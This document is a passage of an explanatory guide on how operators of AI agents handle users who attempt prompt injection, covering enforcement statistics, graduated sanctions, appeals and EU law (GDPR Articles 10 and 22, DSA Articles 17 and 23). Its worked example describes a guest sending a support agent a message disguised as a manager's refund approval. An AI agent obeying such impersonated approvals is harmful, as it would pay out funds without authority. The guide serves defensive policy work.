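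Anthropic warns API customers based on violations across their entire account. Banned consumers can log in to appeal, delete their account or export their data, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. This is a useful safeguard because someone banned by mistake need not lose months of work.

Anthropic also publishes enforcement totals. The figures below come from the 2025 and 2026 editions of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*.

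| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 690,000 | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 398,000 |
| Successful appeals | 1,000 | 42,000 |
| Successful appeals as a share of appeals | About 3% | About 11% |

The 11% covers only the roughly 3.5% of banned users who appealed. If every ban without an appeal was correct, about 0.4% of all bans were wrong. If those bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, 11% of all bans were wrong, or about 1.2 million. The true rate is probably in between, since innocent people have more reason to appeal, but some give up or never see the notice. The totals also cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so they don't measure anything specific to prompt injection.

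An operator can measure its errors better by having a second analyst, who hasn't seen the first decision, review a random sample of suspensions, including those that users didn't appeal.

### A ladder of responses

| Response | Evidence needed | Who decides | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra check or short delay | One high injection score | Software | When the check passes |
| Staff approval for payments, outgoing emails and deletions | Several flags, or one suspicious tool call | Software | After 30 days without a confirmed attempt |
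| Warning | One confirmed attempt in the user's own text | Analyst | When the strike expires |
| Temporary suspension | A confirmed repeat after a warning, or serious harm in progress | Analyst, except for a short emergency hold | On a fixed date, or after a successful appeal |
| Closure | Deliberate serious harm, or further attacks after a suspension | Two analysts | Only after a successful appeal |

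Suppose a guest sends the hotel company's agent a message disguised as a manager's approval for a large refund. The detector gives the message a high score, so the software holds the refund for staff to review. The guest can still ask about parking or change a booking. An analyst reads the message, checks that the guest wrote it and sends the guest a warning.

The warning might read, "On 3 November, your account sent a message that appeared to impersonate a member of our staff. Please don't do this again. If you didn't send it, or we misunderstood it, reply to this email." This tells the guest what happened without revealing the detector's score or threshold. The guest can also reply by email if a thief has changed the account's password.

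If the account sends eight more versions the next day, the analyst has good evidence of persistence and can suspend the account for a fixed period. If the new messages come from an unfamiliar device, the analyst should first check whether someone has stolen the account. Restricting the refund tool is better than suspension whenever it removes the danger, because it harms an innocent guest much less.

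Security testers who follow the operator's testing policy need a way to work without earning strikes. The operator can let them register test accounts and still log their attempts. Registration shouldn't excuse everything, since a real attacker might register too.

### Automated decisions and suspected offences

Combining a user's flags to judge how likely they are to attack is profiling under the GDPR. Article 22 generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In contract and consent cases, the person must be able to get human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

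A few seconds' delay almost certainly doesn't reach this level, and losing access to a shop's chatbot probably doesn't either. Suspending an account that someone needs for work might. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled against Uber over its deactivation of drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, finding that human involvement in the decisions was little more than symbolic. An analyst who approves hundreds of suspensions a day without reading the messages would be an equally weak safeguard.

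Article 22 can still apply when an operator buys risk scores from a vendor. In the SCHUFA case, also in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A vendor's risk score for users could be treated the same way if operators suspend nearly everyone who scores above a certain threshold.

Article 10 of the GDPR restricts the use of data about criminal convictions and offences, and private companies generally need specific authorisation in EU or national law to process it. It is unclear when a security suspicion becomes data about an offence, and national rules differ. The operator should record what happened, such as "sent eight messages posing as staff", and avoid labels such as "hacker" or "fraudster". Article 10 may still apply, but a description of what happened is more accurate than a label and easier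 for the user to challenge.

### Reasons and complaints under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers only certain online services. Article 17, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires hosting services, which store information that users provide, to give clear and specific reasons when they suspend an account for illegal content or a breach of their terms. Online platforms are hosting services that also spread this information to the public, and larger platforms must offer a free complaints system in which staff supervise the decisions.

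The hotel company's site is probably an online platform, because hotels publish descriptions on it. If the company suspends a hotel for planting an injection there, it should give reasons and, unless the company is a small business, handle any complaint from the hotel. It is less clear whether these rules cover a guest's private conversation with the support agent.

Article 23 requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only after a warning and for a reasonable period, as Prighter sets out. Platforms must consider the number of violations, their share of the user's posts, their seriousness and, if possible, the user's intention. Many injections aren't manifestly illegal content, so the article usually won't require a suspension. Its factors are still a sensible way to decide whether to suspend a user, and they closely match the counts, rates and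 weights above.

General chatbots are a harder case. In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which brings extra duties from January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that it remains to be seen whether the Commission will designate the chat function separately. A search engine isn't necessarily a hosting service, so the designation doesn't settle whether Article 17 protects someone suspended over a private chat.

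OpenAI's and Anthropic's suspension figures aren't directly comparable, because the companies' reports differ in scope and OpenAI counts some warnings as suspensions. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* includes the ChatGPT interface among the services it covers, while Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) applies only to some aspects of Claude.ai. Whatever the DSA requires, any operator can give users reasons for a sanction and a way to complain, and both help the operator find its own mistakes.

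### Shared lists and expiry

Companies may want to share lists of attackers, since someone banned from one service can move to another. Sharing these lists also spreads mistakes. If ten companies each wrongly suspend 57 different people and share their lists, 570 innocent people could lose access to all ten services.

Keyed hashes offer less protection here because every member needs the same key to match users across companies, so any member can test guesses about who is on the list. The entries are therefore likely to be personal data for every member that can match them to its own customers. National law may also require permission to share the list. In the Netherlands, for example, companies generally need a permit from the data protection authority to share a blacklist containing data about criminal offences.

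Sharing attack text, malicious domains and the addresses of poisoned pages is usually safer than sharing information about people, and often more useful, because it helps other operators stop the attack whoever sends it. A company that does share information about people should include the evidence and an expiry date, and the recipient should investigate before suspending anyone.

Records kept inside the company need expiry dates too. An operator might delete unconfirmed flags after 30 days, let confirmed strikes expire after 90 days and keep the reasons for an account closure for a year. It can adjust these periods based on how soon attackers return. It should keep the analyst's short explanation of a sanction for as long as the sanction lasts. The GDPR also gives users the right to see their data and have mistakes corrected, though an operator may sometimes withhold details that would expose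 its detection methods.

If an appeal succeeds, the operator should remove the strike and any restriction on linked accounts. It must also tell everyone who received the incorrect record that it has been corrected or deleted, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.
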